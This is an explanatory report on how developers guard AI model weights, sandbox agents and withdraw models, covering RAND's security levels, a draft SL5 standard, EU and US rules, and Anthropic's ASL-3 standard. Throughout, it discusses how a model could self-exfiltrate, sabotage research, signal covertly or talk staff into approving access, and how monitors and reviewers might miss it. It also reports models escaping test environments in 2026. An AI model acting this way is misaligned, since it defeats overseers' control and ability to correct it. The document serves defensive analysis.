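# Guarding AI model weights, restricting AI agents and withdrawing models as safeguards against loss of control

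## Model files, restricted environments and withdrawal: what each can stop

Companies that develop large AI models can try to keep control of them by guarding the files that contain a model, running it in computing environments that limit what it can access, and taking it out of service. The first two are ordinary computer security measures, used to protect trade secrets and to keep faulty or hostile programs away from other people's data. AI developers now also use them against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot reliably stop or correct it. How much each safeguard helps depends on how control fails. Guarding the files does not stop a model from misbehaving on the developer's own servers, and a developer that shuts down those servers will not stop a copy running on someone else's.

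### The files and the servers that load them

A stored AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training software adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, described the weights as massive matrices, or tables of numbers. The weights of leading models take up terabytes of storage. One trillion numbers at two bytes each, for example, take up two terabytes.

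Engineers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so a developer holds several files for each model. Some of these files are more dangerous than the version customers use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that staff may work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public model's safety filters.

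To answer a request, a server first loads the model's weights into the memory of its chips. Software turns the user's text into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The server runs these through the model, produces new tokens one after another, and translates those back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). This process, called inference, consists largely of matrix multiplications (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025). Inference doesn't change the weights, but the server has to read them for every request, so a developer that sells a model's answers cannot keep every copy of its weights in offline storage.

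Nothing in this process ties the weights to the company that made them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists what a thief would need to use a stolen file. The first requirement is computing power, which the report put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The second is the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which a thief might work out from the weights. Making the file costs far more. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights gets the trained model without that expense, and the developer cannot monitor the copy or switch it off. A thief can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart warned.

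All of this concerns hosted models, which run on servers that the developer controls or contracts for and which customers reach over a network. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download. Guarding the weights of such an open-weight model no longer keeps them from anyone, so RAND saw no value in securing particular copies after release.

### Agents, and the two machines they use

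A chat model takes in text and returns text, and any action that follows is up to the person who reads it. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can set off actions directly. Bolin describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the user's instructions to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of requesting another tool, which can take hundreds of rounds.

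The model itself never executes anything. As Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) write in *From model to agent*, it "only proposes a tool call", which another program has to carry out. That program usually runs on a different machine from the one that holds the weights. In the version of Codex that Bolin describes, commands run on the user's own computer, while inference requests go over the network to a server. In the service that Xu and colleagues describe, which is for developers building their own agents, commands run in an isolated environment on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* similarly distinguishes the "brain", meaning the company's model Claude and its harness, from the "hands", meaning the environments and tools that carry out actions.

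Codex can also work with an open model on the user's own machine (InfoQ, 2026). The model's weights are then on the same computer where Codex acts.

When an agent acts on a machine separate from the servers that hold its weights, escaping its restricted environment does not give it the weights. It still needs a reply from the inference server for each further step, so the developer can stop it by withholding replies. Programs that the agent has already started will keep running, since ordinary code does not need the model. The separation is weakest inside AI companies. Delaney and colleagues observe that models in internal use often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and even model weights. An agent there may be able to reach the weight files from the machine on which it acts.

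### Four routes to loss of control

Researchers do not agree on a definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in laws, policy reports and academic papers, and found that they differ on how capable the system has to be and whether people could ever regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, concentrates on severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), is broader and covers cases where an operator can no longer constrain the system or return it to an earlier safe state. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a still broader definition, which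 includes any case where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

The broader definitions are more useful for judging what one company can do with its own files and servers, because they include failures that the company could still repair. Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees, from deviations that people can contain fairly easily, through great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, to human extinction. A developer's safeguards have to take effect long before the third degree.

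The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a severe loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has or can gain the opportunity. Guarding files, restricting environments and withdrawing models all act on the third condition. Stix and colleagues recommend concentrating on this condition because researchers still understand too little about the other two. A developer can limit a model's opportunities without first establishing what the model would do with them.

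Control can fail in at least four ways. The simplest is that a person, either an outside attacker or an employee, steals the weights. Security specialists use the term "exfiltration" for copying data out of a guarded place. The developer can't correct the stolen copy or shut it down, so from the developer's point of view control is already lost, though the strictest definitions don't count a theft as loss of control while the thief controls the copy. A thief who strips out the safety training and runs the model with little protection may well lose control of it too.

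The model may also copy its own weights out, which is called self-exfiltration. It would have to reach the files, move terabytes of data past the developer's defences and find an outside machine with suitable chips. The result for the developer is much the same as theft. Delaney and colleagues set theft and self-exfiltration apart from every other kind of harm because exfiltration "removes the model from the developer's control entirely".

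A model can also stay where it is and misuse the access it has. Delaney and colleagues are concerned here with sabotage inside AI companies, such as a model corrupting its successor's training data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes a less obvious form, in which a model alters some figures, hides inconvenient results or steers researchers towards dead ends. An agent with a network connection can also break into other organisations' computers while its weights remain on the developer's servers, as happened in July 2026.

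In the last route, people keep running a model that they should have stopped. This can happen without any undetected misbehaviour. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes the case of a society so dependent on AI systems that its members cannot collectively decide to turn them off. A single company can become dependent in a similar way, on a smaller scale, when a model earns a great deal of money or does much of the company's research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that control could be lost if people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

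These routes can combine. A model with access to security settings could misuse that access to prepare a copy of its own weights, and the longer people keep a suspect model running, the more time it has to do so.

### What each safeguard covers

Weight security covers the measures that keep a model's weight files from leaving the systems that hold them. These include controls on who can read the files, protection of the surrounding buildings and networks and, at some developers, egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. RAND's scale of five security levels is a common way to describe how strong this protection is. In its report, RAND considers weights easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data, partly because most people who use a model never need to read the full file. A developer can instead give them an interface that returns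 answers and resists copying. But the report explicitly excludes misuse of legitimate interfaces, and a model can do harm through its answers or commands without moving its weights.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside it can reach. An agent acts inside the sandbox, but the weights are normally stored outside it, so sandboxing doesn't stop a thief who attacks the inference server. It helps prevent self-exfiltration to the extent that the agent would have to reach the weights through its own commands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges sandboxing effective at limiting harm but notes that it keeps a system from doing certain tasks directly.

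Withdrawal means ending or suspending access to a model, whether or not the developer keeps the weights. It works only on copies the developer controls. Withdrawing a hosted model is technically simple because the developer can shut off access on its own servers. The publisher of an open-weight model can take down the download page but cannot disable copies already downloaded, and a developer whose weights were stolen cannot disable the stolen copy. A model withdrawn from customers may also stay in use inside the company. According to Delaney and colleagues, the most advanced models commonly run internally for weeks or months before any release.

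| Route | Weight security | Sandbox | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steals the weights | Yes, until the copy has left | No | Not for the stolen copy |
| The model copies its own weights out | Yes, until the copy has left | Partly, by closing paths to the files and the network | Only before the copy leaves |
| The model stays and misuses its access | No | Yes, within the limits set | Yes, once someone notices and acts |
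| People keep running a model that should stop | No | Partly, by limiting harm in the meantime | Yes, but only if they decide to use it |

Withdrawal's two strong-looking entries in the lower half of the table both depend on human judgement, and in the last row the people who would have to act are the ones failing to. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers, automatic interventions that engineers set up beforehand, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. He thinks a system that works against its operators is harder to deal with, because it may have left dormant copies on other devices. If it has, lifting the restrictions too early would bring the original problem back.

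### Security ideas behind the safeguards

Most of the measures developers use apply a few older principles. One is least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. Stix and colleagues apply this to AI systems in two steps. The developer first asks whether the system needs a given resource at all, such as an internet connection, and then restricts what the system may do with it.

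Anthropic's engineers found that limiting the powers of credentials, the digital keys that let a program log in to other services, was not enough. Developers who limit a key's powers still have to assume there are things the model cannot do with it, and that assumption becomes less reliable as models improve. The engineers therefore kept the keys where code inside the sandbox cannot reach them.

Engineers usually build a sandbox from containers or virtual machines. A container separates a program's files and processes from those of other programs, but all the containers on a machine share the core of one operating system. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and has its own operating system. It uses more memory and starts more slowly than a container, but a fault in its operating system does not by itself expose the machine underneath. Neither is perfect, because both are software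 and software has flaws.

An allowlist names the programs or destinations a system may use and blocks all others. In the hosted environment that Xu and colleagues describe, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy server, which checks each destination against an allowlist and lets the operator see the traffic. The proxy also inserts real passwords only for approved destinations, so the model sees only placeholders. How much protection an allowlist gives depends on what it permits. If a permitted website accepts uploads, data can leave through it, regardless of why the site was listed.

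An air gap goes further by leaving a machine or network with no outside connection. Thiergart names it as a possible step towards RAND's highest level, but leaves open whether a company could still run inference under protection that strict. Commercial models have to be available online, so an air gap suits stored checkpoints and dangerous tests better than a public service. Thiergart also doubts that any containment would hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, and thinks the purpose of containment is to gain time.

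Each of these barriers can fail, so security engineers combine them, which they call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares this to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together, since none of them stops every infection. The comparison holds only if the layers are independent. If a sandbox and the proxy that filters its traffic accept the same administrator's password, anyone who obtains it can get past both.

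## RAND's security levels and the rules that build on them

How many security barriers a developer needs depends on who might attack. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024, gives a scale that calls for two independent layers of security against criminals and disloyal employees, four against the ordinary operations of capable states, and eight against those states' highest-priority operations. At the time, several AI companies had promised security in proportion to the risks of their models, but their policies didn't yet contain concrete plans for security measures. A European code of practice and a draft standard for the highest level have since drawn on the scale.

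### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the others included government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. Drawing on the interviews and a review of published cases, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, which it calls attack vectors. Most have been used in real attacks on other computer systems.

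RAND sorted the 38 into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking:

- running unauthorised code;
- misusing someone's password or other credentials;
- undermining the system that controls access;
- bypassing the main security system altogether, for example by finding a less well-guarded copy of the weights.

The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual forms of access such as reading the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence. Human intelligence includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

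RAND also divided attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation. It then asked the experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

Each security level is the protection needed against the attacker class of the same number. RAND generally assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also has the measures in SL1 and SL2.

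| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic encryption | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, hardened interfaces, approval by several people | 2 |
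| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

RAND describes these lists as estimated minimum requirements, not a complete standard. It also warns against averaging security across areas. Heavy spending on software security does not make up for an unguarded door, because a thief needs only one route to the weights.

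### What the levels require

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using a modern cloud provider with sensible settings. RAND considers it sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, and much of it concerns access to the weights. The developer keeps the weights in central storage on dedicated machines and reduces the number of people who can reach them. People who still need to work with the weights use a hardened interface that allows only simple operations and makes the weights hard to copy. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks better interfaces ease this conflict because they let many people use a model while keeping the number who can copy it very small.

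Encryption protects stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4, confines the decrypted data to a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

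At SL5, weights not in production use are kept on a network with no outside connection. The transfer rules are so strict that even authorised staff could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. Engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair a critical fault, even if the service stays down. For weights in production use, which are exempt from this isolation, RAND called for research into hardware that could bring their protection up to SL5. In 2024 it concluded that no one could yet achieve SL5.

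### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 possible by working with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the group's first draft of the standard, version 0.1. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

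The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance or fills in blanks. For example, one control requires an organisation to enforce its own policy on how information flows between systems. The overlay supplies a policy that all data from outside must wait in a separate staging area until it passes a check for hostile content. Version 0.1 covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families and leaves most ordinary security measures to later versions.

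It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. The rooms where people or machines can reach protected models need continuous walls, radio shielding and entrances with interlocking doors, which a company can't easily add to a finished data centre. Chip makers have to build security features into a processor before they manufacture it, so customers can influence the design only before then. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current chips fall short because Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs do not cover physical attacks.

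The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with more thorough vetting and monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Private employers cannot investigate applicants as thoroughly as governments can, so Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need government help with vetting.

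The whole SL5 network is cut off from outside networks. It contains "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building, which hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights. These systems run only tested, cryptographically signed code. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions may make it impractical to train one model across several sites, a problem the draft leaves open.

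Such a network cannot serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to fully automating its AI research and might use its most valuable model mainly for its own work. A model would also have the most opportunity to act against its developer in that setting.

The draft treats the AI inside the data centre as a possible adversary, describing models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat". But version 0.1 contains no measures specific to these models, because defences against states are expected to provide much of the same protection. Later versions are meant to address the rest.

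Some of the design already helps. Research experiments that a model writes and runs are confined to environments outside the weight enclaves, so its code never executes on the machines that hold its weights. The draft also requires shielded racks for those machines, partly because an advanced model could send hidden messages by varying their electromagnetic emissions. The design protects less well against sabotage. To keep research fast, code may run in confined environments on the wider network before it has passed full human review, and a model could quietly spoil an experiment there without reaching the weights.

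### What companies have signed and what the law requires

The SL5 draft is not binding, but the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. To help companies comply, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The research centre CSET describes the Code as voluntary, so its commitments apply to the companies that sign it. The English text of its security rules is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

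Signatories to the Code commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure. Each sets its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to withstand, which must include outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, although the Code doesn't prescribe a RAND level. Signatories also report to the EU's AI Office on how their measures meet the goal and how far they follow recognised guidance. The Code gives the RAND report as an example of such guidance.

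The detailed measures resemble RAND's. Under the Code, a company keeps a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and receives an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device. It encrypts stored weights, uses confidential computing where appropriate and limits the number of people with direct access. It checks which people and programs are allowed to access the weights at least every six months. A signatory can use other measures instead if they achieve the same objectives.

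The Code is more specific than the SL5 draft about models that act for themselves. Its appendix on insider threats includes "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". It lists sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines, as a safeguard against self-exfiltration, and checks of training data for signs of tampering as a safeguard against sabotage. The entries are brief and let the company decide how strong the sandbox should be, but they commit signatories to counting their own models as possible insiders.

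The security commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so a company that withdraws a model from customers but keeps the weights still has to guard them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open-weight models improve, more of the older closed models will become exempt.

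California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, works mainly through disclosure. It requires large developers of leading models to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties clearly include employees, but it is less clear whether they include models. The act does address misbehaving models in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). It also lists exfiltration of weights among its "critical safety incidents", but only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone falls outside that definition.

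New York's RAISE Act follows California closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the duty on unreleased weights in the same words. Developers must also manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including those from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Another law firm, Davis Polk, notes that New York adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and lets the state's attorney general enforce some of the duties.

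As of October 2026, New York's act has not been enforced because it is not yet in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code is voluntary, so regulators can enforce only the duties in the AI Act itself. The American provisions on weights don't refer to a RAND level or any other fixed standard, so a regulator would mostly have to compare a company's conduct with what the company had published about itself, and a vague framework would be hard to breach.

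### From thieves to models

RAND designed its measures to protect weights from human thieves. A model working inside the company has an account from the developer, so unlike most thieves it doesn't have to guess a password, and most of its logged activity is ordinary work. The closest human cases are a disloyal employee and an outsider who has taken over an employee's computer. RAND addresses both at SL3 and observes that measures against the employee also reduce the risk from the outsider.

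The measures that carry over best are those that limit what any account can do. If an interface returns only answers, no one with a valid login can use it to download the weights file. Central storage removes stray copies that an agent might find while searching for something else. Confidential computing protects the weights from other software on the same machine, including commands issued by a model. Networks with no outside connection and limits on outgoing data don't depend on who is sending the data, though RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work without damaging legitimate use.

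Requiring several approvers is also useful, provided that they are human. The SL5 draft requires at least one specially vetted custodian to take part in any operation on the weights. A company might let agents approve routine requests, but if both approvers run on the same model, the second adds little protection. Signed code has a similar weakness. The signature shows that the code passed review, but if AI systems both write and review the code, one model may miss a flaw that another inserted. Thiergart and colleagues already consider that code might contain hostile text meant to mislead an AI reviewer.

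Many of the other measures assume a human attacker, usually one who doesn't yet have access. Guards, locked doors and searches for hidden devices do nothing against a model that reaches the servers through the company's own network. Background checks and contracts that restrict an employee's next job have no obvious equivalent for a model. Multi-factor login stops someone who has only a stolen password, but not an agent that the company has already logged in. These measures still matter if a model persuades or pays a person to help it.

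It is harder to say whether monitoring works as well against an AI agent as against an employee. SL3 includes automated monitoring for unusual activity around the weights. An agent can issue far more commands than an employee and work at any hour, so unusual behaviour may be harder to recognise. But the developer can record everything an agent does, which few employees would accept. SL4 also includes automated and manual attempts to get the weights out, to test the defences. A developer could run the same test with its own model as the attacker, which would measure the risk from the model more directly than a test with human attackers.

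A model that helps with research also learns information that takes up much less space than a weight file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier report's method to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, and finds 44 ways to steal them. Someone could explain some of these insights, such as a training method, in a short conversation or on a single page, so limits on outgoing data give them little protection. A model that passed such a method to outsiders could help them build a similar system that its developer does not control, even though the model itself had not escaped.

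### Where developers stand now

Published estimates of developers' current security levels are imprecise. Thiergart noted in her 2025 talk that this information is not public. RAND's 2024 report said that many organisations had already implemented many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Its 2026 report on research methods went only slightly further, saying that the lower-level measures match good industry practice that most leading developers "might already be implementing", without giving a figure for any company.

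Thiergart said in her talk that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them into data centres. RAND's SL2 requires weights to be kept only on servers, so a developer with weights on laptops would not fully meet SL2.

The evidence suggests that leading developers have the basic measures and lack SL5, but it does not show how many fully meet SL3, the first level designed to stop insiders. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, and in 2026 the SL5 Task Force was still planning for 2028 or 2029 and listing hardware that chip makers do not yet offer. One company, Anthropic, has publicly claimed a level of security between the basic measures and SL5. Its ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to protect weights against most non-state attackers, which overlaps with much of SL3.

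### Whether anyone can keep out a state

Some specialists RAND interviewed doubted that SL5 is achievable, because they thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Many past breaches support this view, including severe ones at US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had spent heavily on security. RAND adds that known cases probably understate the problem, since most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Other experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker.

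The main reply to the doubters is that SL5 doesn't require complete immunity. RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations, weaker wording than it uses for the lower levels. Strong protection is worth having if it makes a nearly certain theft unlikely over the next two years, even though some attacker may eventually succeed. A physical limit on outgoing data also doesn't require defenders to notice the intruder, so it avoids part of the problem with undetected attacks.

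This reply is more convincing for machines than for staff. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from a state attacker, but a company can avoid that problem by keeping each model in one building. It still has to employ people to run the building, and they are equally unsure whether private vetting would keep out a foreign agent. If governments have to do the vetting, a company cannot achieve SL5 by itself. Depending on a government is also risky. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets at home.

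A developer may be able to contain its own model even if the doubters are right about states. A state can send spies, buy equipment and use force, while a model would have to find people to do these things for it. But the model starts with a working account on the developer's network, which a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get.

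## Anthropic's protection of its model files

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy dating from September 2023 that calls for stronger safeguards on more dangerous models.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the AI Safety Level 3 standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The standard is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. The company filters dangerous requests on its own service, but a thief could run a stolen copy of the model without the filters. Anthropic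 therefore designed the standard to stop people who would misuse a stolen model, and any protection it gives against the model itself is largely a by-product.

### Six ways to reach the weights

Anthropic sorted possible attacks into six attack vectors:

1. taking over or stealing employees' laptops, phones and other devices;
2. tampering with outside software, development tools or cloud providers that the company relies on;
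3. breaking into offices or coercing employees;
4. attacking servers and services hosted in the cloud;
5. privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access gains more;
6. exfiltration of the data.

An outside thief would usually get in through a device, a supplier, an office or a cloud server, then gain further privileges and copy the weights out. If an agent is already working on the company's network, only the defences against privilege escalation and exfiltration would protect the weights from it.

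Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for the standard, and it describes many of them as established practice at other security-conscious companies. It considers one control more unusual, a limit on data leaving the systems that hold the weights.

### One request for access

Another control, two-party authorisation, governs who can reach the weights. Anthropic had proposed it two years earlier in *Frontier Model Security* (2023).

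An employee who needs access to the weights first logs in with a small device called a physical security key, then gives a reason for the request. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically after a limited period. In the plans it published in October 2024, Anthropic also said that it would grant only the permissions needed and would give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights.

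With this procedure, a stolen password is not enough to reach the weights. If an attacker has taken over one employee's computer, the second person may still notice that the request makes no sense. Because permissions expire, few accounts have access at any moment, so security staff have less to watch.

An agent that works under an employee's account cannot handle the physical key. But it could give the employee a plausible reason to request access, and a colleague who approves many routine requests may not check this one closely. If the agent runs on a machine where a person is already using approved access, it may not need a new request. So the procedure is a better defence against an agent acting alone than against one that works closely with staff.

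### Staff machines, code changes and decoys

Anthropic uses an allowlist of programs on employees' computers, and claims only that this blocks less sophisticated malicious software. An allowlist controls which programs can start, but not everything an approved program does afterwards. If the company approves a coding agent, other security measures have to limit the agent's commands.

Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing code in the repositories that contain model weights and security systems. Some changes need additional reviews, named teams are responsible for the most important parts, and every change must carry a cryptographic signature. To save time, the company uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. This is reasonable when the attacker is an outside hacker, but it is weaker protection against a flaw that Claude itself introduced. In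 2026 Anthropic said that people increasingly rely on its models to write high-stakes code, so human review now matters more.

Anthropic collects security records in one place, uses software that raises alerts about unusual activity, and sets out decoys called honeypots. Its 2024 plans included fake model weights as decoys. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so an alert from it is unlikely to be a false alarm. A decoy could expose a prying AI agent as well as a human thief, although an agent that searches many files might open one by accident.

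Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent did, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well these protections work. Anthropic paid outside specialists to audit its designs and simulate attacks. It says the audits led to important suggestions, but it did not publish the results of the simulated attacks. It also listed "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the things it still had to reduce, so some of the rules did not yet apply everywhere. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided that the company had met its own standard.

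### Who the standard covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and specifies which attackers this covers.

| Type of attacker | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Groups not run by a state | Political hackers, criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack |
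| States | Broad campaigns that use known techniques | Operations that target Anthropic specifically |
| Insiders | "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and insiders working for a state |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to insiders' access, not their skill. An engineer who is allowed to request access to the weights for an afternoon is a sophisticated insider. Two-party authorisation restricts these people, but the standard does not commit Anthropic to stopping them.

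Until May 2025 the company had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion that month, when it also activated the standard, and gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company argued that the weapons risk comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this is more likely to result from someone finding prompts that reliably bypass the public model's restrictions than from someone stealing the weights. It added that relatively few employees would be capable of a theft.

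The argument works for an insider who keeps the stolen file but not for one who publishes it, since a single theft would then give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic's promise did not cover more sophisticated insiders, but the company said in its announcement of the standard that it would keep improving its defences against them.

### Where a model would fall

The policy's list of attackers includes "internal employees" but not models. If the same test of access applied to an agent, the result would depend on its work for the company. The standard would cover an agent that sorts customer enquiries and has no route to the systems that process weights, because it would count as a basic insider. An agent that helps engineers run those systems could do the most with its access, but it would count as a sophisticated insider and fall outside the standard.

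Merely running on an inference server should not put a model in the second group, because a model cannot open its own weight file unless someone gives it a tool that can.

Anthropic dealt separately with models that act against the company. One of the policy's thresholds covered models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company argued that the danger from such a model generally comes from "autonomous internal sabotage" and does not depend on stolen weights. For these models it required the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case, based on monitoring and on evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own to an acceptable level. This division is sensible for sabotage, but neither document focuses on self-exfiltration, because the security standard is about human thieves and the written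 case is mainly about models that stay where they are.

### Copies on cloud companies' servers

Anthropic also has to protect weights on other companies' computers. Under the standard, it must document how its models meet the same criteria in a partner's environment. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval, code review by several people, activity records and protection against insiders.

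Critics have argued publicly that Anthropic probably does not meet its security standard at the large cloud providers. People at a cloud company can gain access to the machines it operates, and some of these companies, such as Google, have a motive to study Claude's weights because they develop competing models. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and the critics doubted that Anthropic was highly protected against such a team at a company that already had its weights.

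Anthropic's side replied that this threat is outside the policy's scope, as the May 2025 change makes clear. On this reading, someone at a cloud provider with access to systems that process weights is a sophisticated insider. The critics answered that most readers take "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee. They also objected that permission to run a machine is not permission to copy what is on it, and that the company's reading leaves out hundreds of people at other firms whose interests differ from Anthropic's.

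The text supports both sides to some extent. The footnote defines insiders by their access and does not mention an employer, which favours the company, but it is attached to the words "internal employees", which favours the critics. Neither side showed that anyone at a cloud provider had taken weights or could do so unnoticed. If the company's reading is right, though, the standard is weaker than it appears, because it includes no commitment about the people who operate many of the machines that run Claude.

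### From containment to security

The first version of the policy had a broader purpose. Anthropic (2023) distinguished the risks of using a model from "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing one. For example, someone might steal a model and use it to produce weapons of mass destruction, or the company might build a model "which autonomously escapes during internal use".

The ASL-3 measures mainly addressed theft. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would probably not survive for long in the outside world, and that it was unlikely to overcome even simple security measures meant to stop it from stealing its own weights. This was a reasonable assumption about the chat models of 2023, but it is much harder to defend after some of Anthropic's models got out of test environments in 2026.

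Some provisions concerned the model's own behaviour. Anthropic promised to monitor records of internal use for unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world. If it found during training that a model had passed the next danger level, it would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and keep itself running, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks.

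In October 2024 Anthropic removed that last trigger. It made the ability to replicate a checkpoint for further testing instead, because it now thought that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 protection. It also replaced the term "containment measures" with "Security Standard". By version 2.2 Anthropic described its Security Standards as protection against "malicious actors", and mentioned AI systems that subvert their operators' goals only as an example of a future risk.

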